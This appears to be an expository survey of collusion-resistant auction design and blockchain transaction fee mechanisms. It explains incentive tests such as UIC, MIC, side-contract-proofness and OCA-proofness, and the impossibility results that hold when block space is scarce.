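A seller who must choose prices before seeing bids can do badly. Suppose she can make unlimited copies of a digital good and knows only that every value lies between 1 and $h$. Goldberg and Hartline compare her profit with the profit from the best single price chosen with full knowledge of the values. In one case they consider, all $n$ bidders have the same random value $V$, which is at least $v$ with probability $1/v$ for every $v$ from 1 to $h$.

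At any posted price $p$ between 1 and $h$, a bidder buys with probability $1/p$, so the seller earns an average of 1 per bidder. A seller who knew $V$ would charge $V$ and earn an average of $1+\ln h$ per bidder. So for at least one value of $V$, the best single price earns more than $\ln h$ times as much as the posted price. If the highest possible value is 1,000 times the lowest, $\ln h$ is about 7.

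Efficiency suffers more when goods are scarce. Suppose ten bidders compete for one item, which one bidder values at 1 and the others at 0. To guarantee a fraction $q$ of the best possible value, the mechanism must give her the item with probability at least $q$. Since the other bids cannot affect her chances, she must also win with at least that probability when all ten bidders value the item at 1, and by the same argument so must each of the others. The ten probabilities sum to at most 1, so $q$ is at most 1/10. The guarantee shrinks towards zero as the number of bidders grows, whereas the second-price auction always gives the item to the bidder who values it most.

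### Truthfulness with high probability

To avoid these losses, Goldberg and Hartline relax the requirement. A mechanism is $t$-truthful with high probability if, for any coalition of up to $t$ bidders, the mechanism's random choices usually leave the coalition with no profitable lie. The price can then depend on the bids, as long as such a coalition can rarely change it.

Their auction for a good in unlimited supply uses a list of possible prices, say 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For each price, it counts the bids at or above that price and rounds the count down to a point on a randomly placed grid, where each point is twice the one before. It then picks the price with the highest product of price and rounded count, and sells at that price to everyone who bid at least that much. With prices and grid points that double in this way, the auction always earns at least a quarter of what the best single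 price would bring.

Rounding protects the price because a coalition of $t$ bidders can change a count by at most $t$. Suppose 1,000 people bid at least 8, and the grid has points at 630 and 1,261. The auction rounds the count to 630, and five colluders can only move it to somewhere between 995 and 1,005, which also rounds to 630. They could affect the result only if a grid point fell inside that narrow range. For a count of $n$, the probability of this is

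$$\log_2\frac{n+t}{n-t},$$

or about 1.4% here. The auction has to be safe at every price the coalition might bring about, but at lower prices the counts must be larger for the price to compete, so the risk shrinks quickly. The total risk is roughly proportional to $t$ divided by the number of buyers. A seller can keep it low by considering only prices at which she would have many buyers, though she then gives up any larger profit from selling to a few.

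For $k$ identical items, Goldberg and Hartline use the same technique in an auction that achieves, on average, at least 1/32 of the best possible total value. Its risk is roughly proportional to $t/k$, so the auction offers little protection when few items are for sale.

The posted-price theorem still applies to average gains. Because prices in these auctions depend on the bids, a pair of bidders, or even a single bidder, must in some situations gain on average by lying. The relaxed guarantee makes manipulation unlikely to succeed, but does not limit the profit when it does.

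### When colluders can pass goods to each other

A coalition may be able to exchange goods as well as money. *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* (Hagen, 2023) studies this for a buyer who purchases units from several suppliers and can take any quantity. The only mechanism that resists both kinds of exchange offers every supplier the same fixed price per unit, apart from lump-sum payments. If two suppliers were offered different prices, the one with the higher price could sell extra units and pay the other to produce them. The same result holds for a seller who offers units to several buyers.

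A fixed price no longer works when the seller has only a few items. Suppose she offers one item at a price of 2 and draws the winner at random from everyone who accepts. An outsider values the item at 6, and the two members of a coalition value it at 10 and 1. If everyone is honest, the coalition wins half the time and expects to gain 4. If the 1-bidder also accepts and passes the item to the 10-bidder when he wins, the coalition wins two-thirds of the time and expects to gain 5.33.

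Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, propose to solve this with information about who is colluding. They have in mind repeated auctions, in which the seller can train a classifier on past data to label each bidder as a colluder or non-colluder. Their mechanism sells identical items to bidders who each want one. It sets a price from the bids of the labelled non-colluders, serves those bidders first, and then offers any remaining items to the labelled colluders at the same price.

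The price must not depend on the bid of anyone who pays it. The mechanism therefore reads the non-colluders' bids from lowest to highest. At each stage it either sets a price, based on the bids it has read and the known distribution of values, or reads the next bid. The price is always at least as high as every bid it has read, so anyone whose bid influenced the price loses. If bidders are correctly labeled as colluders or non-colluders, no bidder can gain by lying. The coalition cannot gain either, because its members cannot affect the price or take an item from an outsider who is willing to pay it.

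If some labels are wrong, bidding honestly is still the best strategy for bidders who don't collude, but colluders labeled as honest can lower the price. Kudva and colleagues find that labeling honest bidders as colluders does more harm than missing some colluders. Their lower bound on total value falls as more honest bidders are mislabeled. They derive this bound by assuming that the seller knows the distribution of values and that the colluders follow a particular strategy.

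In simulations with 110 bidders and ten items, Kudva and colleagues varied the share of colluders from 10% to 90%. When values were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 90% of bidders colluded, revenue under VCG fell to 49% of its level without collusion. The new mechanism with correct labels kept at least 93%. With labels chosen by coin toss, it kept at least 80% of what VCG achieves without collusion on the worst of three measures (revenue, total value and value to non-colluders), compared with 49% for VCG with collusion and 24% for a posted price. With exponentially distributed values, which include a few very high ones, the figures were 57%, 39% and 38%. Much of the protection in these simulations seems to come from how the mechanism sets prices rather than from accurate detection.

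A classifier trained on past behaviour needs bidders to keep the same identities from one auction to the next. If bidders can easily create new identities, a known colluder can return under a new one.

### Why collusion-proof does not mean Sybil-proof

A mechanism can be safe against every coalition of real bidders and still let a bidder gain by registering false names. Suppose a seller draws one name at random and offers it the only item at a price of 2, keeping the item if the offer is declined. Colluders can pay each other but cannot pass the item on. If there are two bidders, with values of 10 and 3, each has an even chance of receiving the offer, and their expected joint utility is (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5. Neither can change the other's chance or price by misreporting, and the same is true in a coalition of any size. But if the bidder with value 10 can use the item under any name, registering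 a second name raises that bidder's chance of receiving the offer from 1/2 to 2/3 and expected gain from 4 to 5.33.

The collusion test holds the number of participants fixed, since a coalition of real bidders can change only what its members report. A false name adds a participant, which changes the odds of this lottery. False names can also help when posted prices differ between bidders, because a bidder who gets a price of 6 can register again in the hope of getting a price of 2. If the seller has unlimited copies and charges every name the same fixed price, an extra name brings no advantage.

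Yokoo and colleagues show that false-name-proofness is also independent of group strategyproofness. Their example of an auction that is group-strategyproof but vulnerable to false names draws the winner from the bidders who bid more than a fixed price. This differs slightly from the lottery above, where the seller draws a name before asking whether that bidder accepts. The difference matters once bidders can pay each other. At a price of 2, the 10-bidder could pay the 3-bidder to stay out of Yokoo and colleagues' draw, which would raise their joint expected utility from 4.5 to 8.

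For the reverse case, they use VCG with two goods, A and B. One bidder values A at 10, B at 9 and both at 18. The other values A at 9, B at 10 and both at 18. The goods are substitutes, so false names do not help as long as the bids also treat them as substitutes. If both bidders are honest, each wins her favourite good, pays 8 and gains 2. If each instead claims to value only her favourite, they win the same goods, pay nothing and gain 10 each. Both benefit directly, so they do not need a side payment.

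False names can also make a cartel harder to sustain. Marshall and Marx's *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* considers cartels that collect money only from the member who wins, as many prosecuted cartels did. If the auctioneer does not reveal who stands behind each name, a member can promise to stay out, bid under a secret name and keep the item without paying the others. Such a cartel cannot suppress all competition among its members in a second-price auction. A cartel that can collect from its members whether or not they win does not have this weakness.

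## How are coalitions that include the miner tested?

To separate the miner's control over the block from the software's control over prices, Chung and colleagues describe a fee mechanism as five rules:

- the bidding rule says what an honest user bids, given her value;
- the inclusion rule says which bids an honest miner puts in the block;
- the confirmation rule picks the winners from the bids in the block;
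- the payment rule sets what each winner pays;
- the miner-revenue rule sets how much of this money the miner receives, and the protocol burns the rest.

Users can ignore the bidding rule and the miner can ignore the inclusion rule, but the software always carries out the other three. Losers pay nothing, honest users never pay more than their value, and the miner never receives more than the users pay.

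In the second-price auction without burning, for example, the inclusion rule picks one more bid than the confirmation rule, and the miner-revenue rule gives the miner everything the winners pay.

### What a coalition earns

Suppose the miner colludes with a set of users $C$, and the coalition adds a set of fake bids $F$. Let $x_i$ be 1 if user $i$'s transaction wins and 0 if it does not, let $p_i$ be her payment, and let $\mu$ be the miner's revenue. The joint utility of the coalition is

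$$U_C=\mu+\sum_{i\in C}(v_i x_i-p_i)-\sum_{f\in F}p_f .$$

Fake bids enter only as a cost. If $Q$ is the total amount burned, the miner's revenue is everything that real and fake bids pay, minus $Q$. The coalition's payments to itself cancel out, which leaves

$$U_C=\sum_{i\in C}v_i x_i+\sum_{j\notin C}p_j-Q .$$

A coalition can therefore gain by winning places for more valuable transactions of its own, collecting more from outsiders, or reducing the burn. A fake bid that wins at a price of 6 costs the coalition 6 if the protocol burns the whole payment. If the miner receives the whole payment, the coalition gives up only the place the fake bid occupies.

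When the coalition consists of the miner and all users, there are no outsiders to pay it. Its joint utility is then

$$W=\sum_i v_i x_i-Q .$$

For randomized mechanisms, all these quantities are averages.

### The five tests

In the formulas below, $b$ is the users' bids, $b_{-i}$ is all bids except user $i$'s, $b_{-C}$ is the bids of users outside the coalition, and $d$ is any deviation open to the players in question. These tests are ex post because each inequality must hold for every possible set of values and bids.

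**User incentive compatibility (UIC)** concerns a single user:

$$u_i(\text{honest};\,b_{-i})\;\ge\;u_i(d;\,b_{-i}).$$

She may bid any amount, stay out, or add fake bids. The miner follows the inclusion rule, and the other users' bids stay fixed.

**Miner incentive compatibility (MIC)** concerns the miner alone. If $I(b)$ is the block that the inclusion rule prescribes, then

$$\mu(I(b))\;\ge\;\mu(B)-\sum_{f\in F}p_f(B)$$

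for every block $B$ that the miner could build from the real bids and any fake ones. It may leave out real bids, but it cannot change them.

**Side-contract-proofness (c-SCP)** concerns the miner and between one and $c$ users:

$$U_C(\text{honest};\,b_{-C})\;\ge\;U_C(d;\,b_{-C}).$$

The coalition may combine all the moves above. The outsiders' bids stay fixed, though the miner can still leave them out of the block. A mechanism that passes the test for some $c$ also passes it for every smaller $c$, so 1-SCP is the weakest version.

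**Global SCP** concerns the miner and all users together:

$$W(\text{honest};\,v)\;\ge\;W(d;\,v).$$

Here only the true values and the software's rules stay fixed.

**OCA-proofness**, where OCA stands for off-chain agreement, concerns the same coalition but allows a different standard of comparison. There must be a reference strategy $\sigma$ that turns each user's value into a single bid, such that

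$$W(\sigma(v_1),\dots,\sigma(v_n);\,v)\;\ge\;W(d;\,v).$$

The same $\sigma$ must work for all values. Under $\sigma$, each user's bid depends only on her own value, the miner follows the inclusion rule, and nobody pays more than her value.

MIC must be tested separately because c-SCP doesn't cover a miner acting alone. Chung and Shi illustrate this with an auction for one place. If there is only one bid, the bidder gets the place for free; otherwise the highest bidder wins and pays her bid to the miner. A miner who sees a single bid of 10 can add a fake bid of 1 and earn 10 instead of nothing. But the miner and the bidder have a joint payoff of 10 either way, and the auction passes c-SCP for every $c$.

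None of the five tests covers a coalition of some users without the miner, as when the 10-bidder pays the 5-bidder to withdraw from a second-price auction.

### Taking from the protocol or from other users

Roughgarden designed OCA-proofness to stop miners and users from cheating the protocol, for example by moving payments off the chain to avoid a burn. In his original definition, an off-chain agreement (OCA) specifies bids, the contents of the block and side payments. A mechanism is OCA-proof if no such agreement makes the miner and every user strictly better off than the reference strategy does.

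He proves that this amounts to the inequality for $W$, because side payments could divide any increase in the total so that everyone gained.

Chung and Shi also want to stop a coalition from profiting at the expense of other users. Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, show how this differs from OCA-proofness with a third-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins a single place and pays the miner the third-highest bid. Suppose the values are 10, 8 and 5. If everyone bids honestly, the 10-bidder wins and pays 5, so the miner and the 8-bidder together gain 5. If the 8-bidder instead bids 11, he wins and pays 5, and he and the miner together gain 8. The 10-bidder loses the gain of 5 he would have made, and the total for everyone falls from 10 to 8. The auction therefore fails 1-SCP, but it is OCA-proof because honest bidding always gives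 the place to the user who values it most.

But the third-price auction is not truthful, and the 8-bidder would gain from the same lie without the miner's help. A better example is the second-price auction with two places and no burning, where the miner can pay the 5-bidder to bid 7.99. All of the coalition's gain comes from the other two users, and the total for everyone stays the same.

Chung, Roughgarden and Shi see a use for each notion. c-SCP suits settings where the main worry is small coalitions or harm to other users. OCA-proofness can also assess mechanisms in which users do not bid their true values. But for mechanisms that pass UIC and MIC, they consider global SCP arguably the right definition. Honest play is already an equilibrium under such a mechanism, and global SCP requires that everyone acting together cannot improve on it. OCA-proofness allows a comparison with another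 strategy, which users may have no reason to follow.

An odd mechanism, constructed as an example, shows how this can happen. Users pay nothing for a place in the block, and a user with value $v$ is supposed to bid $1/(v+2)$, which is always below 1. The miner fills the block at random from the bids below 1, and takes the highest bids only if there are none below 1.

Suppose there is one place and two users with values of 10 and 8. If they follow the bidding rule, each wins half the time, and the average total is 9. If each bids $v+1$ instead, the miner sees bids of 11 and 9 and gives the place to the user with value 10, for a total of 10. The mechanism is OCA-proof with $\sigma(v)=v+1$, and it passes UIC and MIC, but it fails global SCP. Neither user would follow this $\sigma$ on her own, because either could win for certain by switching to a bid below 1.

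Designers can usually turn such a mechanism into a truthful one by having it apply the bidding rule for each user. Chung and colleagues prove that this conversion preserves UIC, MIC, c-SCP and global SCP, but not OCA-proofness. In the example, the converted mechanism would turn every report into a bid below 1, and users could no longer signal that the miner should pick the highest.

Chung and colleagues also consider a weaker notion, called inclusion-rule-respecting. A mechanism meets it if the users and miner together can reach their highest possible total payoff by coordinating the users' bids in any way, while the miner follows the inclusion rule. Suppose two users value the one available place at 10 and 8, the miner picks between them at random, and the winner pays a price of 4, which the protocol burns. Honest play yields a total of 5 on average, but if the user with value 8 agrees to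 stay out, the total is 6. This mechanism passes the weaker test because the users can reach the best outcome through their bids alone. It is not OCA-proof, because the user with value 8 cannot tell from his own value whether he should stay out. Whether this agreement cheats "the protocol" depends on whether that term includes the users' bidding rule.

### How the tests rank

For truthful mechanisms, c-SCP for every $c$ implies global SCP, which implies OCA-proofness. The first implication holds because $n$-SCP covers the coalition of the miner and all $n$ users. The second holds because honest bidding can serve as the reference strategy $\sigma$.

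The second step requires an honest user to submit only one bid. Chung and colleagues show the effect of this requirement with a free auction in an unlimited block, which confirms everyone if the number of bids is even and nobody if it is odd. The bidding rule tells each user to submit two bids, one of them fake. The number of bids is then always even, so honest play confirms everyone and the auction satisfies global SCP. But the auction is not OCA-proof, because OCA-proofness allows only one bid per user in the reference strategy, and nobody is confirmed when an odd number of users each submit one bid.

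Neither implication can be reversed. The second-price auction without burning passes global SCP and fails 1-SCP, and the mechanism with bids below 1 is OCA-proof but fails global SCP.

A mechanism can also pass 1-SCP and fail both tests for the coalition of everyone. Chung and colleagues' example is a discount auction in an unlimited block. Each winner pays a fixed price, say 8, or half that if there are more than ten winners, and the protocol burns all the money. Suppose ten users each value a place at 9. If they bid honestly, they pay 80 in total and gain 10. If they add one fake bid of 9, eleven bids pay 4 each, so the total cost falls to 44 and the gain rises to 46. The miner and a single user would gain nothing from the fake bid, because it costs 4 and saves that user only 4. The miner and two users would gain, because the fake bid still costs 4 but saves them 8.

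Gafni and Yaish prove that c-SCP implies a version of OCA-proofness with the same limit on the number of colluding users. Under this version, a coalition must not get more than the miner and *all* users together get from honest play. This is easier to meet than c-SCP, which limits the coalition to what its own members get from honest play. Honest users never lose money, so everyone's total is at least as high as the members' total. In the third-price example, the colluders' 8 is more than their own honest 5 but less than everyone's honest 10.

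### First-price and second-price auctions

In a first-price auction without burning, outsiders pay their bids, so $U_C$ is the sum of the members' values and the outsiders' bids among the winning transactions. If the members bid their true values, an honest miner who picks the highest bids maximises this sum. The auction therefore passes c-SCP for every $c$ and, by the same reasoning, MIC, but it fails UIC because it is not truthful.

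The c-SCP result depends on treating the true value as the honest bid. Suppose instead that the honest bid is half the true value, so that users with values of 10, 8 and 5 bid 5, 4 and 2.5 for two places. The miner and the user with value 5 would together have 9, all of it revenue from the other two users. If the miner gave that user the second place, the coalition would lose a payment of 4 but gain a transaction worth 5, for a total of 10. The auction therefore fails 1-SCP under this more realistic bidding rule. It remains OCA-proof, as Roughgarden shows for any common fraction, because the users with the highest values still bid the most.

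The second-price auction without burning passes UIC because it is truthful and false names do not help a user who wants one place. It also passes global SCP and OCA-proofness because the users with the highest values win and nothing is burned. But it fails MIC because the miner can gain by adding a fake bid, and it fails 1-SCP because the miner and the 5-bidder can gain by making a deal.

### The burned posted price

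Now suppose the protocol sets a price $r$ before anyone bids, confirms every bid of at least $r$, and burns all the payments. Suppose also that the block has room for every such bid. An outsider who wins pays $r$, but the protocol burns the same amount, so she adds nothing to the coalition's joint utility. If $m$ fake bids win, the formula becomes

$$U_C=\sum_{i\in C}(v_i-r)\,x_i-rm .$$

We can consider each member separately. A winning transaction adds $v_i-r$ to the coalition's payoff, so it helps only if its value is at least the price $r$. Each winning fake bid costs $r$, and losing fake bids change nothing. The coalition therefore does best with no fake bids and with exactly those members winning who value a place at $r$ or more. Honest play produces this outcome.

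This argument holds for the miner together with any set of users, from none to all of them, so it covers MIC, c-SCP for every $c$, and global SCP. Global SCP implies OCA-proofness. For UIC, the same calculation applies to a single user with an honest miner. Like other posted-price mechanisms, this one also withstands groups of users without the miner.

Suppose the price is 6 and three users value their transactions at 10, 8 and 5. The first two users win and gain 4 and 2. The protocol burns the 12 they pay, so the miner earns nothing from the sale. Including the third user's transaction would cost any coalition 6, but the transaction is worth only 5.

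### Ethereum's version

Ethereum's current fee mechanism, EIP-1559, works almost like this when blocks have room to spare. Its price, called the base fee, depends only on earlier blocks, and the protocol burns all of it. A full block raises the next base fee by 12.5%, an empty one lowers it by 12.5%, and blocks in between change it in proportion to their distance from the target size, which is half the maximum.

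Each user states a tip for the miner and a cap on her total payment per unit of size. She pays the base fee plus the tip, or her cap if that is lower. With a base fee of 6, a tip of 1 and a cap of 10, she pays 7, of which the protocol burns 6 and the miner receives 1. If her cap is 6.5, she pays 6.5 and the miner receives 0.5.

Without tips, the miner would have no reason to include any transactions, and the tests would hold only because being honest is no worse than the alternatives. Roughgarden also allows for a small cost of including a transaction, since a larger block is slightly more likely to lose to a competing one. If this cost is 0.1, users need to tip only 0.1, and the mechanism behaves like a posted price of 6.1. The extra 0.1 covers the miner's cost, which reduces the coalition's joint utility just as a burn does.

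For UIC, Roughgarden assumes that everyone willing to pay this price fits in the block and that nobody bids more than her value. The second assumption is needed because overbidders could fill a block that has enough room for the real demand. Ethereum blocks usually have spare room. Of the 256,595 blocks that Chung and colleagues counted between 1 January and 5 February 2024, only about 2.3% were full. In full blocks, users compete through their tips, as in a first-price auction, and EIP-1559 no longer satisfies UIC.

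### Why the price must be posted and burned

Roughgarden shows that using either a posted price or a burn without the other creates an opportunity for collusion. Suppose the price is 6 and the miner keeps the money. The miner can ask the bidder with value 5 to pay 6 and privately refund part of it, which raises their joint utility by 5. If the protocol burns half of the price, the same deal still raises their joint utility by 2. The miner can profitably collude in this way with any user whose value lies between the burned part and the full price, so the protocol must burn the full price.

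Suppose instead that the protocol burns half of every payment in a first-price auction. A lone user who bids 10 causes a burn of 5, but she could reduce it to 0.5 by bidding 1 and paying the miner privately. For any positive bid that a reference strategy prescribes, a smaller bid would reduce the burn. A strategy of always bidding zero does not work either, because the miner could not tell which transactions are worth most.

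Gafni and Yaish show that the burn has to be constant in a wider class of mechanisms. They study deterministic mechanisms for blocks with one place, and take true values as the reference bids. Every OCA-proof mechanism of this kind gives the place to the highest bidder if her bid reaches some fixed amount $r$, and burns $r$. If the burn varied with the bids, the miner and the winner could leave out real bids or add fake ones to reach the lowest burn. The winner's payment can still vary. The first-price and second-price auctions both fit this description with $r=0$.

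The table shows the results for the main designs. For the two first-price auctions, the honest bid is the bidder's true value. For the posted prices and EIP-1559, the block has room for everyone willing to pay.

| Mechanism | UIC | MIC | c-SCP for every c | Global SCP | OCA-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, no burn | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First-price, partly burned | No | Yes | No | No | No |
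| Second-price, no burn | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Posted price, paid to the miner | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Posted price, fully burned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EIP-1559 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The burned posted price passes every test but leaves the miner with no revenue from users beyond its costs. Chung and Shi prove that if including a transaction costs nothing, any mechanism that passes UIC and 1-SCP must always pay the miner nothing, even when block size is unlimited. Miners on Ethereum still receive newly created coins for each block, regardless of the bids.

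Roughgarden notes that the protocol could instead divide the base fee among the miners of later blocks, which would leave the incentives within a single block unchanged. But none of the tests covers a group of miners who cooperate over many blocks. Such a group could keep its blocks small to push the base fee down and collect more in tips later. Each miner would benefit if the others did this, but would earn more from its own block by filling it. Roughgarden compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In 2021 he knew of no lasting, harmful collusion of this kind on Bitcoin or Ethereum.

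## Can any mechanism pass every test when block space is scarce?

The burned posted price passes every test only while the block has room for everyone willing to pay. Suppose the block has one place, the price is 2, and two users value the place at 10 and 3. Both are willing to pay, so the miner has to choose between them. If the inclusion rule requires a random choice, the 10-bidder gains 8 half the time. The miner earns nothing because the price is burned, so their expected joint utility is 4. If the miner always includes her instead, their joint utility rises to 8, so the mechanism fails 1-SCP. It also fails global SCP, because the miner and both users together expect 4.5 from a random choice and would get 8 if the 10-bidder always won.

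If the inclusion rule instead picked the highest bid, the mechanism would fail UIC. The winner would still pay 2, so the user with a value of 3 could bid 11, take the place and gain 1.

Ethereum's mechanism, EIP-1559, doesn't pass every test either, because it fails UIC when a block is full, as described above. Roughgarden studied a "tipless" variant, in which users cannot compete by offering the miner more, but Chung and colleagues note that it fails all three collusion tests when users compete for space.

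The base fee rises in response, but it takes four full blocks to climb from 2 to above 3. Demand can jump faster than that, for example when a popular digital collectible goes on sale. Chung and Shi point out that a blockchain also cannot enlarge its blocks at will, because very large blocks weaken the security of the process its computers use to agree on the next block.

### Why the miner must earn nothing

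Chung and Shi prove that no design can solve the problem for UIC and 1-SCP together. They start from the result above that any mechanism with both properties pays the miner nothing.

Suppose a mechanism has no randomness and all bids except one user's are fixed. By Myerson's lemma, her bid cannot change the price she faces, say 5. Suppose also that the miner earned 3 when she bid 7 and 4 when she bid 9. The miner could then pay a user with a value of 7 to bid 9. She would still win at a price of 5, so the lie would cost her nothing, and the miner would gain 1. The same reasoning applies to losing bids. The miner's revenue can therefore depend on whether she wins, but not otherwise on her bid.

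Suppose the miner earns 2 more when she wins. If her value is 4.9, her honest bid loses. The miner can ask her to bid 5, which costs her 0.1 and gains the miner 2. If the miner instead earns 2 more when she loses, it can ask a user with a value of 5.1 to bid too low to win, and she gives up only 0.1. However small the difference in revenue, some possible user has a value close enough to the price to make a deal worthwhile. The miner's revenue therefore cannot depend on a user's bid.

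This is true of every user, so we can lower the bids to zero one at a time without changing the miner's revenue. Once all the bids are zero, nobody pays anything, so the miner's revenue must also have been zero under the original bids.

For randomized mechanisms, Chung and Shi treat the miner and one user as a single bidder who values the place at $v$ and makes a net payment of $p-\mu$, where $\mu$ is the miner's revenue. UIC requires $p$ to satisfy the inequalities in the proof of Myerson's lemma, and 1-SCP requires the same of $p-\mu$. Given the winning probabilities, these inequalities determine a payment up to a constant. Therefore $p$ and $p-\mu$ differ only by a constant, so $\mu$ does not depend on the user's bid. Lowering all the bids to zero completes the proof as before.

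An anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested another way to see this when utility and revenue change smoothly with the bid. A user's utility peaks when she bids her true value, so a tiny lie barely reduces it. If the miner's revenue were rising or falling at that point, a tiny lie in the right direction would raise it by more than she lost.

The argument uses hardly any of the miner's powers. The miner follows the inclusion rule throughout, nobody adds a fake bid, and only one user lies.

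### Why a limited block stays empty

A mechanism that pays the miner nothing can still be useful if the block has room for everyone. But Chung and Shi show that if the block holds a limited number of transactions, a mechanism with both properties never confirms any.

Suppose a block has one place and a mechanism without randomness confirms a bid of 5 in some situation. If we add two users who each value the place at 6, at least one of them must lose. The miner can ask the loser to bid 5 and then build the same block as before, with her bid replacing the original 5. She wins and pays at most 5, so she gains at least 1. The miner earns nothing in either case, so their joint utility rises and the mechanism fails 1-SCP.

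If the mechanism is randomized, there must be more newcomers. Suppose the block has $k$ places and a bid of $b$ wins with probability $x$ in some situation. Now suppose $n$ more users join, each valuing a place at $b+g$. At least one of them has a chance of at most $k/n$ of getting into the block, so she and the miner together expect at most $(b+g)k/n$ if they are honest. If she instead takes over the bid of $b$ in the original situation, they expect at least $gx$, which is more than the honest amount when $n$ is large. With 100 places and a bid of 5 that wins 20% of the time, 3,001 newcomers with values of 6 are enough.

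An ex post guarantee has to cover such a crowd even if it never appears, so a mechanism that confirms a single transaction when demand is low fails because of what could happen when demand is high.

The theorem also covers mechanisms that burn fees, include losing bids to set the price, or handle transactions of different sizes. Making a mechanism non-truthful does not help it pass UIC, MIC and c-SCP together, because designers can convert a non-truthful mechanism that passes all three into a truthful one, as described above.

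### Testing only the coalition of everyone

Roughgarden had asked whether any mechanism could pass UIC, MIC and OCA-proofness when the block is full. Without the MIC requirement, the second-price auction without burning would already be an answer, since it passes UIC and OCA-proofness.

Gafni and Yaish show that when a block has one place and the mechanism uses no randomness, only a mechanism that never sells passes every test. They compare every deviation with truthful bidding, which makes their version of OCA-proofness the same as global SCP for truthful mechanisms. As described above, any sale under such a mechanism must go to the highest bidder and burn a fixed amount $r$. UIC then requires the winner to pay the second-highest bid, or $r$ if that is higher. MIC requires her payment to depend only on her own bid, because the miner could otherwise raise the payment by adding or dropping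 losing bids. If $r$ is 2, UIC requires a bidder who bids 10 to pay 2 when she is alone and 8 when a rival bids 8, but MIC requires the same payment in both cases.

This result assumes that the mechanism treats all users alike. Without that assumption, Gafni and Yaish find that a mechanism can pass by offering the place only to one user, fixed in advance, at a posted price that is burned. No one else can compete for the place, but an open blockchain has little use for such a rule.

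Chung and colleagues extend the result to any number of places. Under global SCP, the highest bids must win, since otherwise two users could swap bids and increase the total. The burn can depend only on the number of winners, since otherwise the colluders could imitate whichever block burned less. Let $m$ be the largest number of transactions the mechanism ever confirms. If enough users have very high values, it must confirm $m$ of them. Suppose $m$ is 2 and three users have sufficiently high values of 1,000, 900 and 800. By Myerson's lemma, the two winners pay 800 each. The miner can raise both payments to 899 by adding a fake bid of that amount. The burn doesn't change, so the miner earns another 198.

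### When the mechanism draws lots

Chung and colleagues also rule out randomized mechanisms that pass UIC, MIC and global SCP. With one place, their proof goes as follows.

1. Two users value the place at 10 and 8. Suppose the miner's random draw sometimes selects the 8-bidder and her bid then has some chance of winning. The colluders can make the draw before anyone bids. If it selects the 8-bidder, the user with a value of 10 bids 8 and takes her place. The burn stays the same and the place goes to someone who values it more. To prevent this, the mechanism must give the lower bid no chance.
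2. Because the lower bid never wins, anyone could replace it with another losing bid at no cost. By MIC and global SCP, this must change neither the miner's revenue nor the total utility, so it cannot change the 10-bidder's utility either. Suppose the lower bid is 9.99. The 10-bidder would have no chance if she bid less than that, so by Myerson's lemma she pays an average of at least 9.99 when she wins. The lower bid can be arbitrarily close to 10, so her utility must be zero. It must still be zero if the lower bid is 8, or if there is no other bid.
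3. A lone user therefore gains nothing, whatever her value. By Myerson's lemma, a lone bid then never wins. But if the mechanism ever confirms a transaction, a lone user with a high enough value could recreate that situation with fake bids and gain, so the mechanism fails global SCP.

When the block has more places, the proof starts with enough equal high bids to fill them and one lower bid, then repeats the argument with fewer and fewer equal high bids.

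OCA-proofness is harder to rule out, because users following the reference strategy $\sigma$ may bid something other than their values. Chung and colleagues show that for truthful mechanisms that pass UIC, $\sigma$ must rise strictly with the value once values are large. It may have jumps, but between them there are always values where a slightly lower value leads to only a slightly lower bid. The proof repeats the argument at these values, with $\sigma(v)$ in place of $v$. Therefore, no truthful mechanism that ever confirms a transaction can pass UIC, MIC and OCA-proofness together when block space is limited.

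### What happens if the colluders cannot see the draw

The first step of the proof requires the colluders to know the result of the draw before they settle their bids. This makes sense in Chung and colleagues' model, where the miner carries out the inclusion rule and can make the draw in private. Gafni and Yaish's mechanism has no separate inclusion step. It turns all the bids directly into winning probabilities, and the colluders compare average payoffs. A coalition can still swap two bids, so a higher bid must be at least as likely to win as a lower one, but the lower bid may have some chance of winning.

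The colluders can also drop the lower bid, but this helps only if a lone bidder does well under the mechanism. Gafni and Yaish use this to bound how efficient such a mechanism could be, if one exists. With a single place, it can serve a lone bidder with probability at most $\sqrt2-\tfrac12$, or about 91.4%. For some values, it also achieves at most 84.2% of the highest possible joint utility.

The derivation of the 84.2% limit uses values of 19.8 and 2.4. Suppose a lone user with a value of 19.8 gained 84.2% of that value.

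- If her rival bids 2.4, the coalition must not gain by dropping that bid. She must therefore win at least 82.0% of the time.
- If both users instead value the place at 19.8, the coalition must not gain by dropping one of them. Each wins at most half the time, so the mechanism must leave them enough utility after they pay. By Myerson's lemma, this requires lower bids to have a substantial chance against a bid of 19.8. The 19.8-bidder can therefore win at most 81.5% of the time against a bid of 2.4.

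These requirements contradict each other, so the lone user must gain less than 84.2%.

Gafni and Yaish rule out any lottery whose winning probabilities stay the same when all bids double or halve. Colluders could shrink all their bids to escape a burn without changing their chances of winning, so such a mechanism cannot burn anything, which leads back to an impossibility result. They also rule out mechanisms that assign the place with the same total probability whatever the bids, including every fully efficient mechanism. *A Small Collusion is All You Need* describes the remaining case as open.

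The table shows what is known about limited blocks for mechanisms that treat users alike. Here, a "solution" means a mechanism that sometimes confirms a transaction.

| Tests | Mechanisms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UIC and 1-SCP | Deterministic or randomized | No solution |
| UIC, MIC and global SCP | Deterministic | No solution |
| UIC, MIC and global SCP | Randomized, colluders see the draw before bidding | No solution |
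| UIC, MIC and global SCP | Randomized, colluders bid before the draw | Open; with one place, at most 84.2% efficient in the worst case |
| UIC, MIC and OCA-proofness | Truthful, colluders see any draw before bidding | No solution |
| UIC, MIC and OCA-proofness | Non-truthful | Artificial solutions exist |

The 1-SCP result does not depend on whether the colluders see the draw, because Chung and Shi's proof compares only average payoffs.

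### Giving up truthful bidding

Hidden bids and known distributions of values can get around some of these results, but a designer can also keep the guarantees ex post and relax the tests. The simplest choice is to give up UIC. *A Small Collusion is All You Need* shows that, when a block has one place, the mechanisms that pass 1-SCP are exactly the first-price auctions with a fixed reserve price that the protocol burns. Bitcoin's auction is one of these, with a reserve of zero, and EIP-1559 essentially is too.

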